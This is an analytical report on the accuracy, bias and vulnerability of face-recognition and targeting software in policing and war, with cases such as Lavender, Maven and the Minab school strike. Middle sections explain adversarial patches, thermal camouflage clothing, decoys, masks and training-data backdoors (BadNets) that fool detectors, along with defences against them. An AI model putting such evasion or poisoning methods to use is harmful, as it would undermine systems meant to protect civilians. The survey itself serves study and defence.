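In the Chelmsford field test of Corsight's software, Liberty Investigates reported the opposite pattern in misses, with the system correctly identifying Black participants more often than others. The system identifies people the police want to stop, so this higher rate put Black people on the watch list at a disadvantage, because they were more likely to be caught than white people on the same list.

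If facial recognition software generally gives higher match scores to faces from one group, it will produce more correct matches and more false ones for that group at a fixed threshold. The National Physical Laboratory found this pattern when it ran Corsight's software on recorded street video. At a loose threshold of 40, the software found 97.4% of Black people and 94.2% of white people on the watchlist, but it also wrongly flagged 7.0% of Black people and 0.3% of white people.

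At the threshold of 55 used in Chelmsford, the laboratory's results were less clear. The software found 94% of Black men and 86% of white men, a difference that could be due to chance. More of the Black volunteers had also come on the day when the software worked best for everyone. Only three people set off false alerts, too few for a comparison between groups.

The laboratory considers a system equitable if the differences between groups are not statistically significant or make no practical difference to the people affected. The first criterion is easier to meet in a small test because even a large real difference may not be statistically significant. At a threshold of 50, the difference in false alerts was significant. For a list of 18,000 pictures, the laboratory estimated an overall false alert rate of one in 1,900, which is within the police guideline of one in 1,000, but the estimated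 rate for Black women was about one in 375, which exceeds the guideline.

Eight of the London Metropolitan Police's ten false alerts in the year to September 2025 involved Black people. With only ten cases, the long-run share could plausibly be between 44% and 97%. Whether eight is disproportionate also depends on what share of the people who walked past the cameras were Black. If half were Black and the software was equally likely to misidentify anyone, the chance of eight or more of the ten false alerts involving Black people would be about 5%. If 30% were Black, the chance would be less than 0.2%.

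Even an unbiased algorithm could produce such a result if the watch list contained many Black people, because each is a possible false match for a Black passer-by. The Office of the Policing Chief Scientific Adviser's *Operational testing of facial recognition technology* states that an earlier laboratory test of the force's software found settings at which results did not differ significantly between groups. The ten alerts are a good reason to keep counting, but they can't establish how large the bias is or whether the algorithm causes it.

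### A threshold set on one population and used on another

Suppose an army tests Cognitec's software on white volunteers at home and chooses a threshold of 0.80. With the laboratory's gallery, it would expect 40 false matches for every 100,000 people who are not on the list. If it then used the same threshold on a population with the 5.5% FPIR that the laboratory found for Black people, it would get 5,500 false matches per 100,000.

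If 100 listed people were also present and the software found 99 of them, 71% of matches would be correct in the first population and under 2% in the second. The operator's screen would not show this change. NIST notes that a system normally uses one fixed threshold because it cannot adjust to whoever is in the picture.

Developers often recommend a threshold based on their own trials, whose participants may differ from the people a customer will search for. NIST advises customers to run their own tests and to set the threshold for whichever group has the highest FPIR. An army would find this hard, because showing with reasonable confidence that the FPIR is below one in 100,000 would require about 300,000 searches of people from the region with no false matches.

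False matches become more common still if the people on the list resemble the people in view. NIST found that two people of different sexes or from different regions are perhaps 10 to 100 times less likely to match falsely than two people of the same sex and region. It therefore estimates false matches from three things: who passes the camera, who is on the list, and how often the software confuses each pair of groups:

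expected false matches ≈ Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢ × FMRᵢⱼ × nⱼ

Here pᵢ is the number of unlisted people from group i who pass the camera, nⱼ is the number of people from group j on the list, and FMRᵢⱼ is the false match rate between the two groups. The formula applies to software that compares the probe with each gallery entry separately.

In a mixed city, most people on a list will differ from a given passer-by in sex, age or origin. But a list of suspected members of one armed group will consist mostly of young men from one region, and the drones will film other young men from the same region. The table shows how this affects the number of false matches for a hypothetical list of 2,000 people, assuming that the software confuses people from the same demographic group 25 times as often as people from different groups.

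| Situation | Listed people from the passer-by's group | FMR within the group | False matches per 100,000 passers-by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Test with a mixed list | 250 | 1 in a million | 32 |
| Field, list and crowd from one group | 2,000 | 1 in a million | 200 |
| Field, group with a 15 times higher FMR | 2,000 | 15 in a million | about 3,000 |

The last row uses the 15-fold gap between Polish and Ghanaian men. Together, the two effects raise false matches almost a hundredfold, even though the software, threshold and list length stay the same.

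### Whether better algorithms and stricter thresholds solve the problem

Developers can reply, with a lot of truth, that these gaps come from old software and loose settings. *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*, published by Biometric Update, reports that the version the laboratory tested dates from 2020 and that Cognitec has updated it several times since. IDEMIA Public Security, whose algorithm the Home Office bought as the replacement, advertises a top-tier result for fairness in false positives in NIST's 2026 tests.

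The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) largely supports Idemia. In tests on the same volunteers and custody pictures, the highest score for two different people was 3,051 and the lowest score for a true match was 3,981. Any threshold between those values gave no misses and no false positives in any group.

The gap was also much smaller at a looser match threshold. When the overall false positive identification rate (FPIR) was 5%, the FPIR was 3.5% for white people, 6.3% for Asian people and 6.6% for Black people, a difference that could be due to chance. Cognitec's software had a more than 100-fold gap at a lower overall FPIR.

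A perfect score on 401 people does not rule out errors. Sixty of the volunteers were Black women, which implies roughly 590 searches for Black women who were not in the gallery. Even if those searches were independent, zero errors would be compatible with a true error rate as high as one in 200. The true rate is probably much lower, but this test can't show that it is low enough for a weapon.

A very strict threshold also moves the inequality from false positives to misses. When the laboratory raised the threshold until the Idemia algorithm found only 90% of people overall, the algorithm found 97% of Asian men and 82% of Black women. In a strike, missing a target is usually less serious than killing a bystander, so a very strict threshold is often worth using. But if the software is meant to recognise people whom the force must not attack, such as its own soldiers or local aid workers, misses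 would put the groups it recognises worst in the most danger.

The error-free range depends on good pictures too. The laboratory's photographs had about 200 pixels between the eyes, compared with 4 in the outdoor recordings taken from 100 metres with an ordinary lens. With pictures that poor, every threshold produces errors, so the operator must again choose between missing targets and accepting false matches. British police forces faced the same choice and accepted false matches to get more leads.

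Better software and strict thresholds can make differences in error rates between groups small when the images are good, the developer has tested the software on the groups it will be used on, and the user does not loosen the threshold. An army fighting abroad may not meet any of these conditions.

### Target profiles that treat men as fighters

A weapon that targets a category of people can be biased even if its recognition software makes no mistakes. Suppose a target profile includes every man of military age as a fighter. A district of 10,000 people has 3,000 such men and 150 fighters, 140 of whom fit the profile. A flawless detector would select all 3,000 men, fewer than 5% of whom would be fighters. It would select 2,860 civilians, all of them men, and miss the ten fighters who didn't fit the profile.

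Testing the detector would not reveal this bias, because the test would measure how often the software correctly recognises a man of military age, and that rate could be 100% in every ethnic group. The bias lies in the decision people made, before the software ran, to use men of military age as a stand-in for fighters.

A commander could argue that sex and age are still useful evidence because most fighters are young men. In this example, knowing that someone is a man of military age raises the probability that he is a fighter from 1.5% to 4.7%. That increase could justify a closer look, but 4.7% is far too low to overcome the presumption that he is a civilian.

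Software can also learn such a rule without anyone writing it down. Suppose analysts recorded men killed in earlier strikes as fighters unless somebody proved otherwise, and a developer trained a network on those records. If 40 of every 100 men recorded as fighters were civilians, a network that reproduced the records perfectly would score 100% when tested against them, but would be wrong about 40% of the men it labelled as fighters.

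Removing sex and age from the data would not reliably prevent this, because height, clothing, gait and riding a motorcycle can all indicate that someone is a young man. More training on the same records would only make the network reproduce the analysts' mistakes more closely. To find the error, someone would have to investigate independently who the dead men were.

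## Disguise, decoys and attacks on the recognition software

Most of the errors described so far are accidental, but in war the people a weapon targets also try to make it fail. A detector that misses 10% of undisguised tanks in a test will probably miss more in combat, because the enemy will look for ways to make it miss. The enemy can interfere in four ways.

| Interference | What the opponent does | What the opponent gains |
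| --- | --- | --- |
| Evasion | disguises a real target | the system misses it |
| Decoys | builds something that resembles a target | the attacker wastes a weapon |
| Impersonation | makes one person or object match another's record | the system spares a fighter or selects someone else |
| Tampering | alters the training data or the gallery | the system makes errors the opponent chose in advance |

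### Why a small change can fool a detector

Images that score exactly at a detector's threshold form the decision boundary, and an opponent only has to push an image across it. Suppose a very simple detector multiplies the brightness of each pixel, x, by a weight, w, and adds up the results:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

The opponent darkens every pixel that has a positive weight and brightens every pixel that has a negative one. If each pixel changes by a small amount ε, the score falls by

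ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

If an image has 40,000 pixels, the weights are about 0.001 in size, and each pixel changes by 1% of the brightness range in the direction that lowers the score, the score falls by 0.4, so a tank that scored 0.7 now scores 0.3. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move the score by only about 0.002. This is why dirt on the lens rarely hides a tank, but thousands of tiny changes that all lower the score can. Real networks are more complicated than this sum, but they respond to small changes in a similar enough way to have the same weakness.

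An enemy can't adjust every pixel in a drone's camera image, so researchers who study physical attacks print a pattern that covers part of the object and changes that part strongly. They use a computer to search for a pattern that lowers the detector's score across many example images.

Many patterns that fool recognition software in computer tests fail outdoors. *AdvScene* (2026) lists what a printed pattern has to survive, including the printer, the camera, sensor noise, and changes in viewpoint, distance and light. Distance is especially damaging because, from far away, light and dark details of the pattern can fall within one camera pixel. The camera then records only their average, and their effect is lost. In *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025), even patterns designed to work at several distances failed in most of the hard cases where the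 wearer moved sideways or turned.

Printing also changes the colours. *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025) reports that 99% of pixels differed between digital patterns and their printed versions. This figure doesn't measure how large the differences were or how much they weakened the patterns.

### Patterns on vehicles seen from above

In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) simulated printed decals on vehicle roofs. The table shows how often a decal hid the vehicle from one image-labelling network when the camera pointed almost straight down.

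| Altitude | Attack succeeded |
| --- | --- |
| 19–30 m | 69% |
| 30–40 m | 18% |
| 40–50 m | 7% |
| 50–63 m | 4% |

Across all altitudes, success also fell with angle, from 29% within 10° of vertical to zero beyond 60°. Changing the light from morning to evening made less difference.

The decals hardly worked on object detectors. Between half and nine-tenths of their apparent success came from simply having an object of that size on the roof, whatever its pattern. Shrestha and colleagues then printed a decal, put it on two die-cast model vehicles and photographed them from distances corresponding to the simulated altitudes. The decal failed in all 21 pairs of pictures. With so few pairs, the true success rate could still be as high as 13%, and full-size vehicles outdoors might give a different result.

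Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, report a stronger effect on real cars filmed from about 40 and 60 metres, with printed patterns reducing the detector's confidence to between 20% and 75% of its normal level. Patterns laid on the ground around the car worked best in digital tests, but patterns on the roof worked better outdoors, probably because they stayed aligned with the car as the view changed.

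These results do not show that an army could reliably hide its trucks this way. A drop in the detector's confidence causes a miss only if the confidence falls below the detection threshold. The patterns' designers also had full access to the detector, a 2018 model, and an enemy might not have that access. Woo and Lee's table of outdoor results cites a 2022 paper by other researchers, so the measurements may be older than the article.

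In the same article's computer tests, a random pattern on the roof cut the detector's mean average precision from 56% to 20%, and an optimised pattern cut it to 6%. An army may therefore get much of the benefit of an optimised pattern by covering part of a vehicle with almost anything, without any knowledge of the enemy's software.

### Clothing that hides people

Patterns have worked better on people at close range. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images*, tested clothing with insulating patches that look cold to a thermal camera. Eight volunteers turned on the spot 3 to 7 metres from the camera. The detector missed them in 80% of images indoors and 77% outdoors. It missed them in 7% and 8% when they wore ordinary clothes, and in 27% and 23% when the same kind of patches were placed at random.

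The effect dropped quickly beyond 8 metres. It also weakened above about 30°C, when the patches were nearly as warm as the wearer, and when people crossed their arms over the pattern. *Thermal Topology Collapse* (2026) reports a 93% success rate for wearable cold patches against another thermal detector, at distances of 4.8 to 8.4 metres. The rate was 100% up to 6 metres and 85% at the far end of that range.

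Most surveillance drones stay much farther away. The computer tests in *Thermal Topology Collapse* left out anyone less than 120 pixels tall, and the standing man in the earlier drone footage was about 17 pixels tall. The close-range results matter more for a small attack drone in the last moments of its approach. Even then, the operator or software may already have chosen the person from farther away, where the clothing had no effect.

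An enemy also may not know which detector a weapon uses, but this secrecy only partly helps the weapon's owner. A pattern that Zhu, Huang and colleagues designed against one detector hid its wearer from a newer one in 42% of physical tests. A pattern designed against several detectors, not including the newer one, did so in 63%. *VFACamou* (2026), which describes patterned clothing meant to defeat drones, reports success rates from 14% to 96% in computer tests, across two sets of results on eight detectors.

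### Decoys and camouflage in Ukraine

A decoy works because it only has to match the target profile. A wooden rocket launcher can't fire, but it can look like a working one in a photograph. If a detector finds ten real launchers and forty convincing copies, only 20% of its detections are real, however well it recognises the shape of a launcher. The owner can also replace any copies the attacker destroys.

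The Washington Post reported in August 2022 that Ukraine had deployed wooden copies of HIMARS, a US rocket launcher. Russian drones found the copies and passed on their positions. According to Ukrainian officials, the copies drew at least ten Russian cruise missiles within a few weeks. People were probably looking at the drone images, so the episode shows that decoys can fool a whole targeting process, not that software is especially easy to fool.

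Russia uses decoys to exhaust air defences. The Associated Press reported in November 2024 that unarmed decoys made up more than half of the drones Russia was sending towards Ukraine. A defender who can't tell decoys from armed drones has to either use ammunition on every drone or let some armed ones through.

Satellite pictures from 2023 showed Russian bombers with car tyres laid across their wings. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in 2024 that tyres on the wings make it hard for many computer vision models to recognise an aircraft, according to the military news site The War Zone. Moore was giving a general judgement about such models, not a measurement on a weapon, but it suggests that an enemy can deliberately create a distribution shift with easily obtained materials.

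### Impersonation and masks

An impostor can fool face recognition software if the template it computes from his face is close enough to someone else's, even if he wouldn't fool a person. A fighter could try to match someone on a list of friendly troops, or a commander could send out a double. Vehicles can cause the same confusion without any disguise. Russia and Ukraine both use T-72 tanks, so correctly identifying a tank as a T-72 doesn't establish which side it belongs to.

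Software can look for masks before it compares faces. For *Long-Range Video Presentation Attack Detection*, Igene, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) filmed about 250 volunteers at distances from 1 to 100 metres. Some wore cloth, rigid or silicone masks, and others wore hats, wigs or scarves. The software had to distinguish plain faces, partly covered faces and fakes. The best of four networks was right 98.5% of the time overall and recognised 99.8% of the fakes.

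Accuracy depended heavily on the camera. With a telephoto lens, every network stayed above 94% at 100 metres. With a phone at 75 metres, where the eyes were only about 8 pixels apart, accuracy fell to 94% for the best network and 65% for the worst. On other collections that included unfamiliar masks, accuracy was 89% to 94%.

The best network also labelled 3.5% of plain faces as covered or fake. At that rate, it would wrongly flag about 350 people in a crowd of 10,000 with one masked impostor. Many civilians also cover their faces against dust or cold, or for religious reasons, so a covered face is poor evidence of hostility. Igene and colleagues tested how well software detects masks, but not whether the masks could fool face recognition, so their results don't show how often impersonation succeeds.

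### Tampering with the data

An opponent who can add falsely labelled examples to a network's training data can create a backdoor, which leaves the network working normally until a chosen pattern appears in an image. In *BadNets* (2017), Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg trained a road-sign detector that worked on ordinary stop signs but classified stop signs with a small sticker as speed-limit signs. The backdoor still had some effect after they retrained the network for another country's signs.

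Ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal a backdoor, because the test pictures don't contain its trigger. A developer who starts from a network that somebody else trained could therefore inherit one without knowing. *BadNets* shows that this works in a laboratory, but it isn't evidence that anyone has done it to a weapon.

An opponent may be able to corrupt the training data without access to any files. If an army knows that enemy drones are collecting training images, it can park its launchers under distinctive covers for months and remove the covers when fighting starts. The enemy's network may have learned to recognise the covers rather than the launchers, and so may miss the launchers once they are uncovered.

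Tampering with a gallery is simpler still. If an informant with a grudge submits a neighbour's photograph under a commander's name, the software will correctly match the neighbour to that photograph, and a better algorithm will do so more reliably. A photograph that blends two faces could match both people. An army can reduce these risks by limiting who may change the gallery and by requiring photographs from independent sources, but it may have only one photograph of a target.

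### Defences, and opponents who know about them

One defence is to add a different kind of sensor, so that a disguise has to fool both, but this does not always work. *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern* (Zhu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes clothing designed to fool systems that combine ordinary and thermal cameras. It succeeded 99.6% of the time in digital tests and 71.0% in physical tests. The survey *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems* (2026) concludes that developers should test sensors together, because a system's resistance to an attack on one sensor is little evidence that it can resist an attack on both.

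The effect of disguise and decoys also depends on how the system combines its two sensors. If both must detect a target before the weapon fires, a decoy has to fool both, but a real target can escape by fooling either one. If one detection is enough, decoys work more easily and real targets find it harder to escape. Requiring both sensors to agree is safer for bystanders, but it makes the weapon miss more real targets.

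Another defence is adversarial training, in which developers add correctly labelled examples of disguised targets to the training data. In computer tests, this cut the thermal clothing's success rate from 86% to 75% in a study by Zhu, Huang and colleagues, but from 86% to 28% in *Thermal Topology Collapse*. Much of the gap is probably due to the amount of adversarial training, since the first team used one disguised image for every nine clean ones and the second used five for every clean one.

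Training a detector on more disguised examples can make it less accurate on ordinary images. When Zhu, Huang and colleagues tried a related defence with randomly placed patches, using two or three patched images in every ten lowered average precision on ordinary images by more than 10%. *Thermal Topology Collapse* does not report such a drop for its heavier training. In its tests, the defence kept most of its benefit when the opponent adapted, with patterns redesigned against the retrained detector succeeding 37% of the time instead of 28%.

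Other defences find a suspicious pattern and erase it from the image before the detector runs. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 defences on 94,000 images with patterns from 13 types of attack. Average precision for finding people was 31% without a defence and about 76% with the two best defences. One of them, NutNet, took about 70 milliseconds per image. The other, PAD, took about 30 seconds, during which a drone flying at 20 metres per second would cover 600 metres.

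Zheng and colleagues found that opponents can get past most defences if they know how those defences work. PAD held up relatively well, but it was slow, and in physical tests it sometimes mistook people for adversarial patterns and erased them from the image. This fault would be dangerous in software that checks for civilians near a target.

Training on a wider range of patterns made some defences more effective against unfamiliar patterns. One defence's average precision on a pattern it had never seen rose from 4% to 71%, but another's rose only from 18% to 22%. A developer can't know in advance whether such training will help much against a new enemy pattern.

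### Lawful tricks, perfidy and the cost to civilians

Article 37 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, allows ruses such as camouflage and decoys. It forbids killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by perfidy, which means inviting the enemy to believe that the law of war protects someone, with intent to betray that belief.

| Conduct | Lawful? | Why |
| --- | --- | --- |
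| Hiding a tank under netting or a printed pattern | yes | a ruse that claims no legal protection |
| Building a wooden rocket launcher | yes | a ruse |
| Pretending to surrender, then shooting the captors | no | perfidy |
| Dressing as a civilian to get close to soldiers and kill them | no | perfidy |
| Painting a red cross on an ammunition truck | no | misuse of the emblem, even if it harms nobody |
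| Putting a pattern on a bus full of civilians so that software sees a military truck | no | not perfidy, but it exposes civilians to attack |

Fighters who wear civilian clothes only to escape do not commit perfidy under Article 37, because they do not use the disguise to kill, injure or capture anyone. The disguise still makes the civilians around them look more suspicious.

The rule's application is less clear when a pattern makes software classify a tank as an ambulance, though any person would recognise the tank. One argument is that the pattern deceives no human being and so invites nobody's trust. Another is that if an army relies on software to recognise ambulances, deceiving the software also deceives the army. The second argument seems stronger for an autonomous weapon, since no person looks at the image before the weapon fires.

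Disguise can put more civilians at risk even if the software makes no mistakes in matching people to a target profile. Suppose a profile based on uniforms selects 45 fighters and 5 civilians. The fighters then change into civilian clothes, so uniforms no longer identify them, and the attacker chooses to switch to a profile of young men carrying large bags, which fits 40 fighters and 360 civilians. The share of selected people who are fighters falls from 90% to 10%.

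A pattern can also make a detector report something that isn't there, which Zheng and colleagues call an appearing attack. This wastes a missile if the pattern is on an empty field, but could kill the passengers if it is on a bus. Lawful decoys can also endanger civilians, because a cruise missile aimed at a wooden launcher near a village is as dangerous to the villagers as one aimed at a real launcher.

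Missed detections can also kill civilians if the software is meant to find people and stop a strike. In the thermal experiment, random, unoptimised patches hid about a quarter of people. A civilian whose clothing or load happened to break up their heat pattern might go unnoticed in the same way.

False surrenders endanger people who really surrender. After an ambush under a white flag, soldiers may trust the next flag less, and a developer could respond by setting a weapon to require stronger evidence of surrender. Even when the enemy breaks the rules, the treaty requires an attacker to consider civilians and take precautions to spare them, and the attacker must do so using software that the enemy has made less reliable.

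## Identification errors in recent wars

Public evidence of identification errors in war comes mostly from leaks, journalists and groups that count civilian casualties. It is much less exact than a NIST benchmark, but it covers causes of error that a benchmark leaves out, such as an outdated record or a phone that changed hands.

### Lavender and the list of 37,000 people

In April 2024, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew news site Local Call described Lavender, software that the Israeli army used to identify suspected members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad in Gaza. Their sources were anonymous Israeli intelligence officers. Lavender is a decision-support system that reportedly relies mostly on data about people's contacts and behaviour rather than images.

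*Israel’s Use of AI-DSS and Facial Recognition Technology*, by the legal scholar Emelie Andersin for the Lieber Institute, describes how the Lavender system reportedly works. Developers trained it on labelled data to learn the attributes of known militants. It then looks for similar patterns in the rest of the population, such as how people communicate, their names and nicknames, and whether they use devices previously associated with militants. It gives each person a score from 1 to 100. Someone has to choose the score at which a person becomes a target, so Lavender involves the same trade-off between misses and false positives as face recognition.

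Lavender generated at least 37,000 target recommendations in the first six weeks of the war, with a reported error rate of 10%. According to Yuval Abraham's original +972 article, the rate comes from a manual check about two weeks into the war. Intelligence staff took a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had marked and judged about 90% of them to be affiliated with Hamas. The army then approved the system for wide use.

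The 10% is therefore the share of selected people who were wrongly selected, so the precision was 90%. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. Sampling error makes that number uncertain. With a sample of 300, for example, the true rate could plausibly be from 7% to 14%, or about 2,600 to 5,200 people.

The same result would look excellent if reported as a false positive rate. Gaza had about 2.3 million inhabitants, so 3,700 mistakes would mean that Lavender wrongly selected about one in 600 of the people who belonged to neither group. The army could truthfully have said that the system classified about 99.8% of them correctly.

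The 10% error rate probably understates how many people on Lavender's list were legally protected, because the check measured affiliation with Hamas, not legal status. Andersin cites insiders who said that the army loosened its criteria for counting someone as a Hamas operative, and that Lavender's selections came to include police and civil defence workers. If one in ten of the people whom the staff would have counted as correct were such workers, 19% of the list would have been wrong instead of 10%.

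One of the officers, identified as B., blamed most of the mistakes on phones. Lavender used phones to identify suspects, B. said in remarks quoted by Common Dreams, so if a suspect gave his phone to a son, an older brother or "just a random man", the army would bomb that person at home. In such a case, the error was assuming that the phone still belonged to the same man, though the software may have analysed its history correctly.

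The human check could hardly catch such errors. The excerpt of the original article in Longreads (2024) describes officers who spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was male, and who did not have to examine the raw intelligence. A target's son or brother would also pass this check. B. told the magazine, "I had zero added value as a human". At 20 seconds each, one officer could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks.

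A second system, reportedly called Where's Daddy, tracked the people on the list and signalled when they came home. The army often bombed them there. Fortune (2024) reports that the army accepted as many as 15 or 20 bystander deaths for each junior operative. A strike could therefore kill a whole family whether or not the target had been correctly identified.

The army disputes much of this account. It says that the data is only advisory and that people make the key decisions (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2024). In a statement to the Guardian, the army described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence sources and denied that it was a list of people eligible for attack. Nover points out in *Israel’s lethal AI* that the army did not deny Lavender's existence.

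Both sides agree that people approved the strikes but dispute how much those people checked. The number of recommendations that officers rejected would be good evidence, but the army has not released it. The 20-second figure therefore rests on the testimony of a few witnesses, who may have described the worst period or the least careful units. Still, their accounts are specific enough to take seriously, and several of the witnesses admitted taking part in the practice.

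### Face recognition at Gaza's checkpoints

Israel also uses face recognition on Palestinians in Gaza. Andersin describes checkpoints with remotely controlled cameras, which the research group Forensic Architecture documented, and a programme run by Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit. The unit used Google Photos, among other tools, to find faces in crowds and "grainy drone footage". The New York Times revealed the programme in March 2024 and named Corsight as the other main supplier. Corsight is the Israeli firm whose software Essex Police used in Chelmsford.

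Whistleblowers said that the system had flagged civilians as wanted Hamas militants and that soldiers had wrongly arrested and interrogated them. There are no public figures for how many people the cameras scanned, how many they wrongly flagged, or what threshold the army used.

The National Physical Laboratory's test of Corsight's software on street video roughly indicates how much the threshold could matter. At the rates the laboratory measured, a checkpoint that scanned 100,000 people who were not on the list would produce 170 false matches at a threshold of 55 and 1,200 at 45. The software version, the list and the faces in Gaza were all different, so the real numbers could be much higher or lower.

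Google Photos was an odd choice for identifying people at a checkpoint. It is a consumer product that groups the faces in a personal photo collection, where the owner already knows most of the people who matter and confusing two cousins does little harm. A checkpoint requires an open-gallery search, in which most people should match nobody.

A correct match can also lead to a wrongful arrest at a checkpoint if an analyst put an innocent man on the wanted list. The whistleblowers' accounts do not establish how many wrongful arrests followed correct matches and how many followed incorrect ones. The accounts concern arrests, and there is no public evidence that a face match alone led to a strike. Andersin treats a link between face recognition and Lavender as a possibility that investigators have not established.

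### Maven in Somalia, Syria and Iraq

Project Maven's detectors reached Somalia in December 2017. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), a study for the casualty monitor Airwars, compares alleged US strikes there in the two years before and the two years after. Airwars had tracked such strikes since 2007. *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) summarises the counts, which can be used to calculate deaths per strike.

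| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes reported to have harmed civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Civilian deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. At the earlier rate of civilian deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, which accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, from about nine in 64 to at least 31 in 153, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

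Maven might have caused the larger number of strikes, since its purpose was to find more targets faster. But shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". His administration loosened a rule that had required commanders to have near certainty that the target was present and that civilians would not be harmed. It also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes and made more use of private contractors. Any of these changes could have raised civilian deaths without new software.

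A better study would compare strikes that used Maven with similar strikes that did not, but nobody outside the military can do this because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. Shabibi accepts that this makes AI's role almost impossible to establish, and concludes only that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm. The figures support that conclusion, but they would be equally consistent with a detector that made each strike slightly safer while looser rules made strikes more dangerous.

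Maven's first detectors often found less than 30% of objects correctly in unfamiliar terrain, according to Manson's book. Palantir, the company behind the Maven Smart System, told Airwars and The Intercept that its technology is critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war", which may be true of later versions.

The software's role is clearer in the raid near the Syrian village of Barisha in October 2019. US special forces were attacking the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, and most surveillance was trained on it. Three farm labourers were driving home about 300 metres away. According to Shabibi, Maven detected their vehicle, which the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Helicopters killed two of the men. The third, Barakat, lost his right arm.

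This would have counted as a correct detection in a test, because the vehicle was there and the software found it after people had overlooked it. The error came next, when the commander treated a vehicle near the raid as a threat. If Maven had missed the vehicle, the men might well have got home. A more sensitive detector can therefore increase the number of civilians killed if people assume that whatever it finds is hostile.

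The US military rejected Barakat's claim of harm. It opened a second review after an NPR investigation but never released the results. Maven's part in the attack became public only in 2026, through Manson's book, so anyone who studied the case in the first six years would have attributed it to human observation alone.

In February 2024, the US military acknowledged for the first time that computer vision had helped identify targets for specific strikes. Airwars reports that these included strikes in Iraq, that local sources reported up to three civilian deaths, and that the US Department of Defense later admitted one civilian casualty. The Independent's *‘We want to use it for everything’* (2026) identifies Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student, as the first civilian killed in strikes that the US has acknowledged as AI-assisted. The admission does not show whether the software misidentified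 anything, since a missile that hits the right target can still kill civilians nearby.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, about an hour after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that investigators for the UN Human Rights Council counted 157 dead, 123 of them children. Iranian state media reported 182 dead.

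The evidence points to a US Tomahawk cruise missile. Just Security notes that the United States is the only country in the war known to operate Tomahawks, and that a preliminary US military inquiry found American forces likely responsible. As of October 2026, the US government had not formally admitted responsibility.

The school had once been part of an Iranian naval base. *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (Washington Post, 2026) uses satellite pictures to trace its separation from the base. A wall had stood between them since 2015, the school had its own entrances by early 2016, and Google Earth showed a play area there by 2017. But the building was still on the US target list in 2026. One person familiar with the strike said it was listed as a factory. Another knew of an arms depot in the same area and could not say whether the military had confused the two.

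The US Defense Intelligence Agency keeps a database of thousands of possible targets, each with a number and an agency responsible for updating its entry. According to Völkerrechtsblog, intelligence officers should check old entries against newer imagery from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency before a strike. Recent imagery would probably have shown the wall and the playground.

The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that an analyst noticed changes at the site years before the strike, but that others missed the analyst's note because the military's computer systems did not exchange data. In a July 2026 letter, Senator Kaine's office asked why the school stayed on the list for years after American intelligence had warned that it should be removed.

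The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) describes alerts in the Pentagon's target-development platform that told users to re-verify old intelligence. Cohen reports in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that senior commanders bypassed such warnings for "expediency" as they rushed to supply targets at the start of the war. Cohen's sources say this contributed directly to the Minab school strike.

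These accounts attribute the error to an old record and to the people who should have checked it. The missile apparently hit the location its operators had set, and none of the accounts describes software misclassifying an image of a school as a military building.

Many people suspected AI because it played a large part in the wider campaign. The Washington Post reports that the Maven Smart System, which used Anthropic's AI model Claude, suggested targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior US officials who say the system also helped choose the weapons. It could have passed on the school's old entry, with precise coordinates and a high priority, without anyone looking at the site again.

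Several current and former officials have told reporters they doubt that AI caused the error. A former senior defence official told The Washington Post that the site was probably on a target list long before Maven, since the United States had planned for a war with Iran for decades. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former officials who blame the people who compile such lists. Officials also called an error by AI-assisted targeting software unlikely, according to Just Security. Many of these people are anonymous, and some may want to protect a programme they worked on, but the age of the record supports their account.

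AI most plausibly contributed by speeding up targeting. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports that more than 1,000 targets were struck in the first 24 hours, about one every 86 seconds. Officers could have had longer than that for each target, because much of the list existed before the war and many people could work on it at once. Still, three people familiar with the vetting process told The Washington Post that the pace may have left older targets without an updated check.

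Better software could arguably have saved the school. A program that compared old and new satellite pictures of every site on the list could have flagged the wall, the separate entrances and the play area. Jack Shanahan, the general who first directed Maven, said after the strike that giving a model current and accurate data is the biggest challenge. But such a program would have helped only if commanders had acted on its alerts, and they reportedly overrode the alerts they already had.

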